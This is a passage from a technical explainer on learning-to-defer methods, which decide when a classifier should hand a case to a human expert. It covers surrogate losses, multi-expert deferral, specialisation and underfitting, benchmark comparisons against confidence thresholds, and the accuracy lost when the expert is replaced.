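When the loss is minimized, 1 / (1 + exp(−r)) equals e(x) / (e(x) + a(x) + c), where e(x) is the model's error rate and a(x) is the expert's. The system defers when this fraction is above one half, or equivalently when e(x) > a(x) + c. For expert 1 with c = 0, the fraction is 0.33 on group A, 0.83 on B and 0.43 on C. Changing c requires refitting r but not the classifier. The loss works with any classifier, but in the experiments the frozen scores came from a network already trained on the expert's decisions.

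Threshold correction did slightly better on the photograph collections that Narasimhan and colleagues tested. The trained score did better on artificial data where the classifier was too simple to estimate label probabilities well. This is expected because threshold correction relies on two probability estimates, and any error in them carries over to the decisions. The experts in all these tests were models.

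### Changing the deferral rate without refitting

The number of cases a radiologist can read varies from week to week, so a hospital may want to change the deferral rate often. The density-ratio method of Soen and colleagues allows this with a frozen classifier and a single score that ranks the cases.

The method gives each record two weights, one for the model and one for the expert. When error is measured as right or wrong, a correct answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong one has a weight of exp(−1/γ), where γ is a setting the designer chooses. At γ = 0.5, the value used in the main experiments, a wrong answer has a weight of 0.135. The model's weights produce a version of the data dominated by cases the model gets right, and the expert's weights produce one dominated by cases the expert gets right.

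The designer then trains a small network to tell the two versions apart. A low score means the case is more typical of the expert's version than of the model's. The system ranks new cases by this score and defers the lowest-scoring ones to the expert first. The score requires only the image. If it also required the expert's reading, the system would save her no work.

With expert 1, the average model weight on group B is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.135 = 0.784 and her average weight is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.135 = 0.957, so the ratio of the first to the second is 0.82. The same calculation gives 1.05 on group A and 1.13 on C, so the system defers B first, then A, then C. This is also the order of her advantage over the model. If she has time for 20% of the cases, the hospital sets the threshold just above the scores for group B. If it later wants her to read more, it raises the threshold without changing the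 network.

For right-or-wrong errors, Soen and colleagues prove that the method leads to the optimal rule at one chosen price, with a threshold that depends on that price. The proof doesn't cover moving the threshold afterwards. If the price isn't zero, the model and the expert also need different values of γ. In experiments on photographs and medical images, a single fitted score worked well over a wide range of deferral rates, but the model and the expert shared the same γ, and the experts were neural networks. A hospital should check team accuracy again at each deferral rate it plans to use.

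### How many of the expert's decisions are needed

All these methods need cases with a reference label and a record of whether the expert was right, but not of which wrong label she chose. In their basic form, the joint losses require her decision on every training image. A rule over a frozen classifier needs her decisions only on a smaller set, which should be separate from the images used to train the classifier.

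Mozannar and Sontag ran a version of Madras and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10 without this separation. As training went on, the classifier's loss on its training images approached zero while the simulated expert's loss stayed the same, so the rule learned almost never to defer to any expert who knew seven or fewer of the ten classes. They suggested using separate data for the classifier and the rule as a possible fix.

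The expert's decisions are usually the scarcest data needed to fit a deferral rule. CheXpert, a public collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays, has training labels that software extracted from radiology reports. Radiologists labelled only a validation set of 200 patients and a test set of 500 specifically for the collection. Mozannar and Sontag used simulated experts for their chest X-ray experiments. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that theoretical analyses of deferral losses generally assume the expert information is available, and treats the cost of obtaining it as part of the training problem.

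When the expert has labelled only some of the images, the designer can predict whether the expert would be wrong on the rest. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on CIFAR-10, using a dataset in which about fifty crowdworkers labelled each of 10,000 images. They kept half of these images for testing and used the other 5,000 to train a network to predict the expert's errors. They used its predictions in place of the expert's record on 50,000 further images, then applied the joint loss to all 55,000. Team accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for a classifier and an expert model fitted separately.

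The simulated expert in this test labeled each image by drawing at random from the crowdworkers' answers for that image, so it represents the average annotator rather than any one person. Getting 5,000 extra readings from one radiologist is also hard.

In the running example, suppose expert 1 reads only 100 images with reference labels, and the hospital already knows the model's accuracy on each group and which group each image belongs to. About 20 of the images come from group C, so the standard error of her accuracy there is 11 points, larger than the 10-point gap between her and the model. If the hospital wrongly concludes that she is better on C, it defers B and C, and accuracy is 88%, the same as under the confidence rule. On group A, the standard error is about 4 points and the gap is 5 points. If the hospital mistakenly defers A along with B, accuracy is 87%, below that of the confidence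 rule.

With 1,000 readings, the standard errors fall to about 3.5 points on C and 1.2 on A, so the hospital would probably find the right rule. A real system also has to discover the groups from the images, which takes more data. Expert 1's replacement would have to supply a new set of readings, unless the hospital uses a rule designed to adapt to a new expert from a few decisions.

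## What tailoring does to the model's own accuracy

When expert 1 leaves, the hospital needs a new deferral rule, and its classifier may have been trained to work with her. In theory that classifier is as good as one trained without her. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best classifier for a team picks the most probable label on every case, whoever the expert is. This is because the classifier's answer only counts on cases the system does not defer, where the most probable label is the best answer.

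Their softmax loss preserves this property. At its minimum, label y has probability η_y / (1 + e). Dividing every label's probability by the same number doesn't change their order, so a hospital that ignores the "defer" output still gets the ordinary best classifier.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. Without these, joint training lowers standalone accuracy in two main ways. The classifier may lose accuracy on cases the expert handles and gain some on cases it keeps, which helps the team while that expert stays. The training loss may also make the labels harder to learn, with no benefit to the team or the classifier.

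Many papers report the classifier's accuracy on the cases it kept instead of its standalone accuracy, which can mislead. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, with 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, the jointly trained classifier was right on 62.8% of the images it kept, while a classifier trained separately from the deferral rule was right on 50.3% of those it kept. But the joint system kept 26% of the images and the other kept 69%, so these figures don't show which classifier would be more accurate on all of them.

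### Specialising on the cases the system keeps

Suppose the classifier in the running example is too small to do well on both B and C. When the hospital trains it on all cases equally, it is right on 95% of group A, 75% of B and 70% of C. When the hospital trains it to concentrate on the cases that don't go to expert 1, its accuracy stays at 95% on A, falls to 50% on B and rises to 80% on C.

Expert 1 decides group B, so the 25-point drop there doesn't affect the team. The 10-point gain on C applies to 20% of cases and raises team accuracy from 0.90 to 0.92. If the tailored classifier decided every case itself, the drop on B would count, and its accuracy would be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.83, compared with 0.86 for the general classifier.

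Mozannar and colleagues write the team's errors in a form that makes this explicit. For each training record, let t be 1 if the classifier is wrong and r be 1 if the system defers. The record then contributes

max(0, t − r) + r · [expert wrong]

If r is 1, the first term is zero for any value of t. Minimising team errors therefore does nothing to correct the classifier on deferred cases, and a classifier with limited capacity can use that capacity on other cases.

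In *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020), Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar trained a classifier together with a policy for consulting a human. They tested this on classifying galaxies and detecting breast cancer metastases. Joint training focused the classifier on cases where the system wouldn't consult the human. It also changed which errors the classifier made, with more emphasis on cases that people find hard. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report* (October 2020) adds that joint training matters more for low-capacity models, because they will make some errors anyway and the training can influence where those errors occur.

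The weight α in Mozannar and Sontag's loss controls the same trade-off. In their simulation with a linear classifier and two groups of cases, setting α to 0 gave an average team accuracy 6.4 points higher than fitting the classifier and expert model separately (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1, over 200 simulated datasets). The simulation measured only team accuracy, but a line fitted to one group won't necessarily separate the labels in the other.

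With a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10, α mattered much less. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raised team accuracy by 0 to 1.3 points, depending on how many classes the simulated expert knew. The two experiments used different values of α, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the theory that a classifier that can learn both groups gains little by neglecting one.

How much accuracy is lost through specialisation also depends on why the classifier does badly on the expert's cases. If the network is too simple or there is too little training data, a general classifier could have learned something about those cases, and the hospital gives up that accuracy. If the expert relies on information that isn't in the image, such as the patient's history, no image classifier would do well on those cases, so the hospital loses less.

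### Joint and staged training

Staged training fits the classifier first, on labels alone, and then fits the deferral rule. It reaches the same optimum as joint training when data is unlimited and models are unrestricted, but with restricted models it can miss a much better classifier-expert team. Mozannar and colleagues construct an example in one of their proofs.

Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only for cases that pass two tests, each a straight-line boundary, and the expert answers "no" to everything. A deferral rule can send her every case that fails the second test, and a linear classifier can apply the first test to the rest. Together they make no errors. The expert is useless on her own, and the classifier isn't much better, because it wrongly answers "yes" to every case that passes the first test but fails the second. Staged training would first look for the single line that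 best fits all the labels, which is generally a different line, and then fit the deferral rule to that classifier.

Finding the perfect pair is hard. Mozannar and colleagues proved that even when a perfect linear pair exists, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a team error rate even slightly below 50%, unless NP and RP, two classes of computational problem that most researchers believe are different, are the same. This is a worst-case result, and their integer program, which has two yes-or-no variables per training record, can find the exact optimum for moderately sized datasets. They also propose a faster surrogate loss. But in a simple simulated setting where a perfect pair existed, all the earlier methods they tested, including the joint losses, failed to find a good one. A hospital that trains jointly may therefore lose standalone accuracy without getting the benefit of specialisation.

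Linear models are also relevant to current practice. Mozannar and colleagues point out that it has become common to take a large pretrained network and retrain only its last layer, which is linear. The part that adapts to the hospital's task then has limited capacity, however large the network is.

### After the expert leaves

Suppose expert 2 replaces expert 1. At first the hospital keeps the old rule, which sends group B to expert 2. Later it refits the rule but not the classifier.

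| Team accuracy | General classifier | Specialised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 86% | 83% |
| Expert 1, deferring B | 90% | 92% |
| Expert 2, still deferring B | 83% | 85% |
| Expert 2, rule refitted | 91% | 88% |

Right after the change, the specialised classifier is still two points ahead. Both systems send B to expert 2, who is right on 60% of it, and keep C, where the specialised classifier is better. A hospital that compared the two classifiers at this point would choose the specialised one.

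Refitting the rule reverses the order. Both systems now send C to expert 2, so the specialised classifier's advantage there disappears. The general classifier takes over group B and is right on 75% of it. The specialised classifier would be right on only 50% of B, so its best rule still sends B to expert 2, who is right on 60%. That 15-point difference on a fifth of the cases produces the three-point gap in the last row. The specialised system also needs expert 2 to read 40% of the images, compared with 20% for the general system.

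Replacing the deferral rule with a confidence threshold doesn't undo the specialisation either. If the specialised classifier is calibrated, its confidence is 0.95 on A, 0.50 on B and 0.80 on C. Deferring the 20% of cases where it is least confident sends group B to whichever expert is on duty, which gives 92% accuracy with expert 1 and 85% with expert 2. The threshold uses no information about the expert, but the classifier's confidence still depends on expert 1 because the classifier was trained to work with that expert.

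The simplest protection is to keep a copy of the general classifier. Mozannar and Sontag's recommended training procedure can produce one if its first step uses an ordinary classification loss. A hospital that saves the network before fine-tuning with α can go back to it when the expert leaves, although a classifier trained on all the data might be slightly better.

### How a deferral penalty blurs the labels

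A joint loss can also lower the classifier's accuracy without any gain for the team. Narasimhan and colleagues found this problem in cases where deferring is expensive. It is called underfitting because the classifier fails to learn patterns that the data would support.

The general form of Mozannar and Sontag's loss shows how this happens. It multiplies the log-probability of each output by a weight, equal to the largest cost of any output on that record minus the cost of the output itself. Suppose a wrong label costs 1 and deferring costs c (less than 1), plus 1 if the expert is wrong. The weights are:

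| Output | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1 | 1 + c |
| Each wrong label | 0 | c |
| Defer | 1 − c | 0 |

Whenever the expert is wrong, every wrong label gets a positive weight. Averaged over cases that look like x, the weights are

η_y + c · (1 − e) for label y, and e · (1 − c) for "defer"

The loss is still consistent. "Defer" has the largest weight when e − ce ≥ a + c − ce, which simplifies to the optimal rule e ≥ a + c. But each label now has the same extra weight, c · (1 − e), whether or not it is ever correct. This is a form of label smoothing, a training technique that shifts some of the target from the correct label to all the others. According to *When More Experts Hurt*, Narasimhan and colleagues identified such a term in both the softmax and one-versus-all losses and considered it redundant.

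This matters more when there are more labels. Suppose the most likely label has a 70% chance of being correct, the expert is right 60% of the time, and c = 0.1. Each label then gets an extra weight of 0.04. With two labels, the likelier one's share of the total label weight falls only from 70% to 68.5%. With 1,000 labels, the extra weights add up to 40 and its share falls to 1.8%. That is still the largest share, so a network with unlimited data would identify the most likely label, but one trained on a finite sample can easily confuse it with another. An earlier paper by the same group as *When More Experts Hurt* also found that the flattening grows with the number of classes. On this calculation, the penalty would have little effect on accuracy in a hospital that only needs "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", but it could greatly reduce the accuracy of a system that identifies a thousand species.

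Narasimhan and colleagues' post-hoc remedy keeps the penalty out of the classifier's training. If the classifier stays fixed, as Soen and colleagues also assume, its standalone accuracy can't fall. But the hospital in the running example then loses the benefit of specialisation and gets 0.90 with expert 1 instead of 0.92. In its earlier paper, the *When More Experts Hurt* group keeps training in a single stage and uses the network's own intermediate predictions to remove the smoothing term.

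### Why several experts make it worse

A hospital with a rota might avoid relying on one radiologist by training its model on all of them at once, with a separate "defer" output for each. In practice, adding an expert can lower both the team's accuracy and the classifier's, even with no penalty for deferring, although it can never lower the best achievable team accuracy.

The usual multi-expert loss adds a term for every expert who was right on a record. At its minimum, the probability of each label is η_y divided by 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. On group A, with expert 1 alone, the likelier label has a probability of 0.500 and the other 0.026. Adding expert 2 lowers these to 0.339 and 0.018. With twenty experts who are each right 90% of the time, they fall to 0.050 and 0.003, so the network has to identify the correct label from a much smaller difference.

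In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil and colleagues describe a related effect on individual training steps. In the softmax version, a record's influence on the network is multiplied by 1 plus the number of experts who got it right. If six experts were right, the record counts seven times as much as in ordinary training. Records that many experts get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates on them at the expense of the borderline cases where the choice between model and expert matters most.

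In *When More Experts Hurt*, Shuqi Liu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with simulated experts who specialised in different dog breeds. Their proposed remedy, PiCCE ("pick the confident and correct expert"), gives a training reward on each record only to the expert with the highest current score among those who were right. The divisor becomes 1 plus the chance that at least one expert is right, so it never exceeds 2 however many experts there are.

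| Team accuracy on ImageNet | 4 experts | 20 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax loss | 57.3% | 52.0% |
| One-versus-all loss | 54.2% | 33.4% |
| Softmax loss with PiCCE | 57.9% | 58.7% |
| One-versus-all loss with PiCCE | 57.6% | 57.8% |

The classifier accounts for much of the decline. With twenty experts, the one-versus-all system deferred only 16% of the images. Even if every deferred image ended in an error, the classifier must have been wrong on at least 60% of the images it kept. With four experts, it was wrong on at most 52% of the images it kept, even if no deferred image ended in an error. Liu and colleagues also measured the classifier's accuracy directly. On all four datasets they tried, it fell as they added experts, most sharply with the one-versus-all loss, but it stayed stable with PiCCE.

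Two of the datasets had real human annotators. On MiceBone, going from two annotators to eight lowered the softmax system's team accuracy from 84.8% to 83.3%, and the share of cases it handled itself fell from 61% to 44%. With PiCCE, the same increase in annotators raised team accuracy from 84.8% to 86.7%. On Chaoyang, adding annotators lowered the softmax system's team accuracy from 98.8% to 98.0% with PiCCE, a smaller drop than the one from 98.7% to 96.7% with the plain loss.

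Montreuil and colleagues object that PiCCE rewards only one expert on each record and penalises every other expert who was also right. The expert with a slightly higher score early in training gets the reward, which increases that expert's lead. In a simulation with a rare specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases that other experts also got right, while Montreuil and colleagues' method chose the specialist 99% of the time.

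Their method, the decoupled loss, trains the label scores with the ordinary classification loss and gives each expert a separate yes-or-no prediction of being right. The experts' records then have no direct influence on the label scores. This is close to the baseline that Mozannar and Sontag take from a 2019 paper by Raghu and colleagues, in which one model learns the labels, another learns when the expert is right, and the system goes with whichever is more confident. Montreuil and colleagues compared it with other losses on CIFAR-10, using simulated experts whose knowledge largely overlapped:

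| Training method | Team, 8 experts | Team, 32 experts | Classifier, 8 experts | Classifier, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, no deferral | 91.0% | 90.8% | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| Decoupled loss | 91.8% | 91.9% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 85.9% | 88.8% | 88.0% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 78.3% | 83.1% | 68.0% |

The classifier columns appear to cover all images, not only those the model kept. Another loss in the comparison had exactly the same team accuracy with every pool of experts, as if it deferred everything, yet its classifier scored about 10%, chance level for ten classes. If the columns do cover all images, the PiCCE system would have been two to three points more accurate if it had never deferred. The decoupled loss preserved the classifier's accuracy, but deferral added only about one point.

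PiCCE and the decoupled loss each do best in the paper that proposed them, but the two papers used different kinds of experts. Liu and colleagues used specialists on ImageNet, where an extra expert adds something, while the other paper's experts were largely redundant. Both papers report that the plain losses reduce the classifier's accuracy as the pool of experts grows.

Protecting the classifier's accuracy doesn't guarantee good deferral. On Covertype, a dataset of forest types, Montreuil and colleagues used five other models as experts. The decoupled classifier reached 94.1%, compared with 92.9% for a classifier trained on labels alone, but the team of classifier and experts reached 93.4%, less than the decoupled classifier on its own.

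Freezing most of the network isn't enough to protect the model's own accuracy either. In a test with real annotators, a pretrained network was frozen and only the part on top that produces the label and deferral scores was trained. With the asymmetric softmax, the classifier's accuracy fell from 89% with five annotators to 47% with twenty. A hospital that wants to preserve standalone accuracy has to freeze the part that produces the label scores too, or train it on labels alone.

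### Telling specialisation from underfitting

Standalone accuracy is not enough to tell a specialised classifier from an underfitted one. Suppose a poorly chosen loss produces a classifier that is right on 92% of group A, 70% of B and 65% of C. Its standalone accuracy is 82%, close to the specialised classifier's 83%. But when expert 1 handles group B, team accuracy is 87% with this classifier, 92% with the specialised one and 90% with the general one.

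A hospital can tell whether its classifier is specialised or underfitted by training a second classifier of the same design on labels alone and comparing the two separately on kept and deferred cases. A specialised classifier is more accurate than the second one on kept cases but less accurate on deferred cases, while an underfitted classifier is less accurate on both. The comparison requires reference labels but no further readings from the expert.

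Stopping training early can produce the second pattern even if the expert's decisions never influence the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag saw this with their version of Madras and colleagues' method, which trains the classifier on labels alone and the deferral rule alongside it. For simulated experts who knew eight or nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes, team accuracy peaked about halfway through training, at 94.5% and 95.1% respectively. The classifier was then right on about 86% of all validation images, while the same kind of network, fully trained on labels alone, reached 90.5% on the test set. By the end of training the rule had stopped deferring, so a designer who selected the network by team accuracy would have chosen the half-trained classifier.

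## How much tailoring gains while the expert stays the same

Tailoring requires readings from the expert and may lower the classifier's standalone accuracy, but it should raise team accuracy for as long as the expert stays. Experiments with simulated specialists have shown gains of 5 to 10 points, but with real annotators the gains have mostly been too small to distinguish from zero.

### What a fair comparison needs

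The size of the gain depends on how many cases each rule defers. For expert 1 and the general classifier:

| Share of cases deferred | Confidence rule | Tailored rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% under both rules | 84% | 90% | 6 points |
| 40% under both rules | 88% | 89% | 1 point |
| Whatever share suits each rule best | 88% (defers 40%) | 90% (defers 20%) | 2 points |

In the second row, the tailored rule has to send expert 1 group B and a third of group A, which lowers its result by a point. The first row applies to a hospital whose radiologist can read only 20% of the images, and the last row applies if her time is free.

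Li and Passonneau compared a jointly trained system with a confidence threshold on primary-school pupils' science answers, but the two deferred at very different rates. The joint system was 80.0% accurate and deferred 8.6% of the answers, while the threshold was 75.9% accurate and deferred 1.6%. Every deferred answer counted as correct. The threshold added 0.74 points to the classifier's own accuracy, or about 0.45 points for each 1% deferred. At that rate, deferring 8.6% would have given about 79.0% accuracy, so most of the four-point gap could come from deferring more. This estimate slightly favors the threshold, because errors usually become rarer as a system defers answers it is more confident about.

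Another approach is to compare deferral rates at equal performance. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, did this for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Two learned methods each reached an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms in one number). One deferred 69% of patients, while the other, which also used the model's uncertainty, deferred 36%.

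The confidence baseline also needs a classifier with the same architecture, training data and training time as the tailored system's. Otherwise, any improvement from a better classifier will look like an improvement from the deferral rule.

### The 2023 benchmark

Mozannar and colleagues compared seven methods on simulated and human experts. Their confidence baseline trains the classifier on labels alone and uses the confidence threshold that gives the best team accuracy on validation data. Choosing it requires some of the expert's decisions, so the baseline isn't fully expert-agnostic, but the threshold is the only number fitted to them. A second baseline, Raghu and colleagues' compare-confidence method, adds a separate model of when the expert is right.

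Their own method uses a new joint loss:

loss = −2 · log(p_y(x) + [m = y] · p_⊥(x))

The new loss counts probability on the correct label and on "defer" equally if the expert got the record right. Unlike Mozannar and Sontag's softmax loss, it therefore doesn't require the network to learn the label of a case it will defer. Mozannar and colleagues mixed the new loss with an ordinary classification loss and tuned the weighting on validation data. When the new loss has little weight, the system behaves like selective prediction.

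All methods used the same learning rate and number of training epochs on a given dataset, and each ran on five random splits of the data. The baseline's classifier therefore had a fair chance. Each method chose its own deferral rate, which is reasonable for finding the best team accuracy because the benchmark put no price on deferring. The results were:

| Task | Expert | Confidence threshold | Compare confidence | Softmax loss | New loss |
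|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, perfect team possible | simulated | 88.2% | 91.8% | 89.1% | 97.9% |
| Artificial data, no perfect team | simulated | 79.7% | 83.6% | 82.8% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10, expert knows 5 classes | simulated | 74.7% | 62.1% | 78.5% | 79.5% |
| Predicting reoffending | people | 67.8% | 67.7% | 66.8% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10H photographs | people | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.9% |
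| Hate speech | people | 92.6% | 92.1% | 91.3% | 92.4% |
| ImageNet-16H, noise level 80 | people | 91.0% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet-16H, noise level 95 | people | 87.5% | 86.8% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| ImageNet-16H, noise level 110 | people | 80.9% | 79.2% | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| ImageNet-16H, noise level 125 | people | 75.6% | 74.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Chest X-rays, pneumothorax | people | 97.2% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 97.6% |
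| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | people | 89.9% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 91.3% |

With simulated experts, the new loss beat the confidence threshold by 4.8 to 9.7 points. On the nine tasks with human annotators, it ranged from 1.0 point worse than the threshold to 1.4 points better, with an average difference of almost exactly zero. The older softmax loss did worse than the threshold on eight of the nine, which may be partly because joint losses can damage a classifier.

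The published accuracies have no margins of error, but these can be estimated roughly from the sizes of the test sets. Each test set was a fifth of the data, or about 240 images for ImageNet-16H. At an accuracy of 75%, the standard error on one such set is 2.8 points. It is about 1 point for airspace opacity on about 800 chest X-rays, and about 0.4 points for CIFAR-10H and hate speech. Averaging over five splits reduces these errors somewhat, and methods tested on the same images share some of the noise. Even so, most of the differences on human tasks are too small to rank the methods.

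Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying compare confidence first and say it outperforms selective prediction. Their results on the artificial data support this. But on the human tasks, compare confidence did better than selective prediction on three and worse on six, and on CIFAR-10 with the simulated specialist it scored 12.6 points lower.

The pneumothorax result also needs care, because four of the seven methods had exactly the same accuracy, 97.8%, as you would expect if they all deferred every image. On two other chest conditions, no human-AI team did better than the human alone, and the model trained with the new loss deferred every image. Deferring everything may well be the most accurate rule available, but it doesn't reduce the human's workload.

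### Why simulated specialists are easy to tailor to

The simulated expert on CIFAR-10 is perfect on five classes and guesses among all ten labels on the other five, so it is right on 10% of those images and 55% overall. (One method in the benchmark had a team accuracy of exactly 55.0%, which is what deferring every image would give.) The classes look different, so a network can learn to tell from an image whether the expert knows its class. A confidence threshold doesn't use this difference, so it defers many images that the expert can only guess at.

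A made-up example shows how strongly the gain depends on this contrast. Suppose a fifth of all cases are difficult, and the model is right on 55% of each half of them. The specialist is right on all of one half and 10% of the other, so deferring all the difficult cases or none gives 55% accuracy on them. Deferring only the half the specialist knows gives (100% + 55%) / 2 = 77.5%, which adds 4.5 points to team accuracy over all cases. If a different expert is right on 60% of one half and 50% of the other, the tailored rule gives (60% + 55%) / 2 = 57.5%, which adds only half a point.

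The benchmark doesn't fully isolate this effect, because the CIFAR-10 test with a simulated expert used a small three-layer network, while several of the human tasks used large pretrained ones. A stronger model makes fewer errors, which leaves less for any expert to correct.

The human tasks also didn't always involve one person. For hate speech and chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues used a consensus of several annotators as the reference label and one randomly picked annotation per case as the expert's decision. The picked annotation may have counted towards the consensus, which would make the expert look more accurate. More importantly, random picks from a group represent its average member rather than a particular expert.

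Averaging over experts can remove the benefit of tailoring altogether. If each image goes at random to expert 1 or expert 2, their average accuracy is 90% on group A and 77.5% on both B and C. That is 7.5 points above the model on C, 2.5 above on B and 5 below on A. The confidence rule already defers C first, then B, then A, so tailoring to this average gains nothing, although tailoring to expert 1 alone would gain two points at each rule's best deferral rate. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that tailoring to a pool of annotators gains little, but weaker evidence about a hospital with one permanent radiologist.

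### How far a threshold gets with real annotators

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence on how people's accuracy relates to a model's confidence. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, they compared thirteen classifiers with three sets of crowdsourced labels on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The classifiers were 84.5% to 90.0% accurate, and the human labels were 81.9% to 82.8% accurate. As a classifier's confidence rose by one percentage point, its accuracy rose by about one point on average, but human accuracy rose by only 0.11 points.

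The model's lead over the human therefore grew with its confidence, which is when a confidence threshold works well. Using the human's answer wherever the model's confidence was 0.6 or lower raised accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, depending on the classifier. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the threshold by comparing accuracies on the test images.

An oracle that took the correct answer whenever the model or the human had it would have gained 7.3 to 11.4 points. Depending on the classifier, that is 4.2 to 6.7 points more than the threshold gained, and no deferral rule could improve on the threshold by more than that. A real rule would add less, because the oracle benefits even when a person gets an image right by luck.

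A real system may gain much less than an oracle would. On the forest-type data in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates*, an oracle would have beaten the best single model by 9.8 points, but Montreuil and colleagues' best system beat a classifier trained on labels alone by only 0.5 points.

### Medical studies

*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) tested deferral on chest X-rays with signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. The results for three ways of reading them were:

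| Who decides | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 80.8% | 76.7% to 85.0% |
| Model alone | 84.7% | 80.6% to 88.7% |
| Model, deferring to a physician when uncertain | 86.9% | 83.5% to 90.3% |

The model could decide up to 79% of the cases itself. If it decided them at the reported accuracy, the physicians must have been about 10 points more accurate than the model on the remaining 21%, even though they were less accurate overall. The intervals overlap, so the gain from deferral is uncertain. A tailored rule would have to improve on 86.9%, not on the accuracy of the physician or the model alone.

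The best-known medical system of this kind is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed it to learn when to use a diagnostic model's opinion and when to use the clinicians' (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*). In UK breast screening, two readers normally examine each mammogram and an arbitration step settles disagreements. Compared with that procedure, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% at the same rate of missed cancers and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical setting as hypothetical, so these results aren't from live use.

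These large improvements show the value of combining the model with clinicians, but not how much of that value depends on knowing the clinicians' error pattern. The comparison is with the screening procedure, not with a confidence threshold at the same workload. The "expert" is also a procedure involving several readers, so fitting a rule to it is closer to fitting one to a pool of annotators than to one person. The rule should therefore be less sensitive to a single reader leaving.

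### What the 2025 and 2026 comparisons add

Some newer comparisons control the deferral rate better than older ones. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* fixed four deferral rates in advance and compared a learned rule with a confidence threshold at each. Both rules used the same model, and the learned rule was final before testing began. On 1,218 test questions, the two rules showed no detectable difference at any of the four rates. Every 95% interval for the difference fell between a loss of 0.48 points and a gain of 0.41 points, so a gain of even half a point is unlikely in that setting. However, both rules deferred to a larger language model with lower overall accuracy, and a learned rule might gain more when deferring to a person with a distinct specialty.

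Soen and colleagues report that their density-ratio method is competitive with common baselines and more robust across different kinds of data corruption. This agrees with the results of Jitkrittum and colleagues' experiments, which also used neural networks as the second decision-makers.

Montreuil and colleagues' decoupled loss changed the case for joint training more than the case for confidence thresholds. With simulated experts on CIFAR-10, it beat a classifier that never defers by about one point. This gain is probably real, because the results varied by only 0.1 to 0.3 points between training runs. But a confidence threshold might also beat that classifier, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from tailoring.

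Another recent approach, *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), uses conformal prediction instead of a trained deferral rule. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels for each case, built to contain the correct one at a chosen rate. The system defers more often as these sets grow, and the designer can shift work between the model and the experts by changing the rate. Over a range of settings, it was more accurate than both the model alone and the best expert alone. As with CoDoC, this shows that deferral helps, but not that the method matches a well-fitted tailored rule.

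### What predicts a gain

With the same classifier and the same deferral rate, two rules can differ only on the cases that one defers and the other keeps. The gain from tailoring is

share of cases swapped × (expert's average lead on cases swapped in − expert's average lead on cases swapped out)

where the lead is e(x) − a(x). For expert 1 at a 20% deferral rate, tailoring swaps group B in and group C out. Her lead is 20 points on B and −10 on C, so the gain is 0.2 × 30 = 6 points. For expert 2 at the same rate, the confidence rule already defers C, where his lead is greatest, and the gain is zero. The two experts have the same overall accuracy and both vary greatly between groups, so neither fact is enough to predict a gain.

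An expert's accuracy can vary a lot without helping a tailored rule if the model's accuracy varies in the same way. Liu, Wei and colleagues found that both people and classifiers did worse on images that took annotators longer to label or caused more disagreement among them, so swapping such images in or out of the deferred set changes little. Tailoring helps when the expert's accuracy differs among cases on which the model is equally confident.

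The difference must also be visible in the input. If a radiologist is unusually good at reading images of children, a tailored rule can learn to send her those images, because a child's chest looks different from an adult's. If she is instead unusually good when she has the patient's earlier scans, a system given only the current image can't identify those cases.

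## Measuring what is lost when the expert is replaced

If expert 2 has different strengths from expert 1, a deferral rule fitted to expert 1 sends expert 2 the wrong cases. The loss depends on which cases go to the wrong decider and how much the model and expert 2 differ in performance on those cases. The calculation below keeps the classifier fixed, so any lasting damage from joint training would add to this loss.

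### Adding up the loss

Suppose the hospital keeps expert 1's rule after expert 2 takes over. Nothing is lost on cases where this rule makes the same choice as the best rule for expert 2. If the old rule defers a case that the best rule would keep, the team's expected accuracy on that case falls by a(x) − e₂(x), where e₂ is expert 2's accuracy. If the old rule keeps a case that the best rule would defer, the loss is e₂(x) − a(x). The best rule always picks the more accurate decider, so neither loss can be negative and the two can't cancel out:

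regret = average over cases of [wrongly deferred] · (a(x) − e₂(x)) + [wrongly kept] · (e₂(x) − a(x))

The square brackets equal 1 or 0, as in the training losses. Regret is the best team accuracy achievable with an expert minus the rule's team accuracy with that expert. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* derives the same sum for the regret of any rule. If each deferral carries a penalty c, a wrong deferral adds c more to regret and a wrongly kept case adds c less.

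For expert 1's rule used with expert 2, the sum is:

| Group | Share | Old rule | Best rule for expert 2 | Accuracy gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
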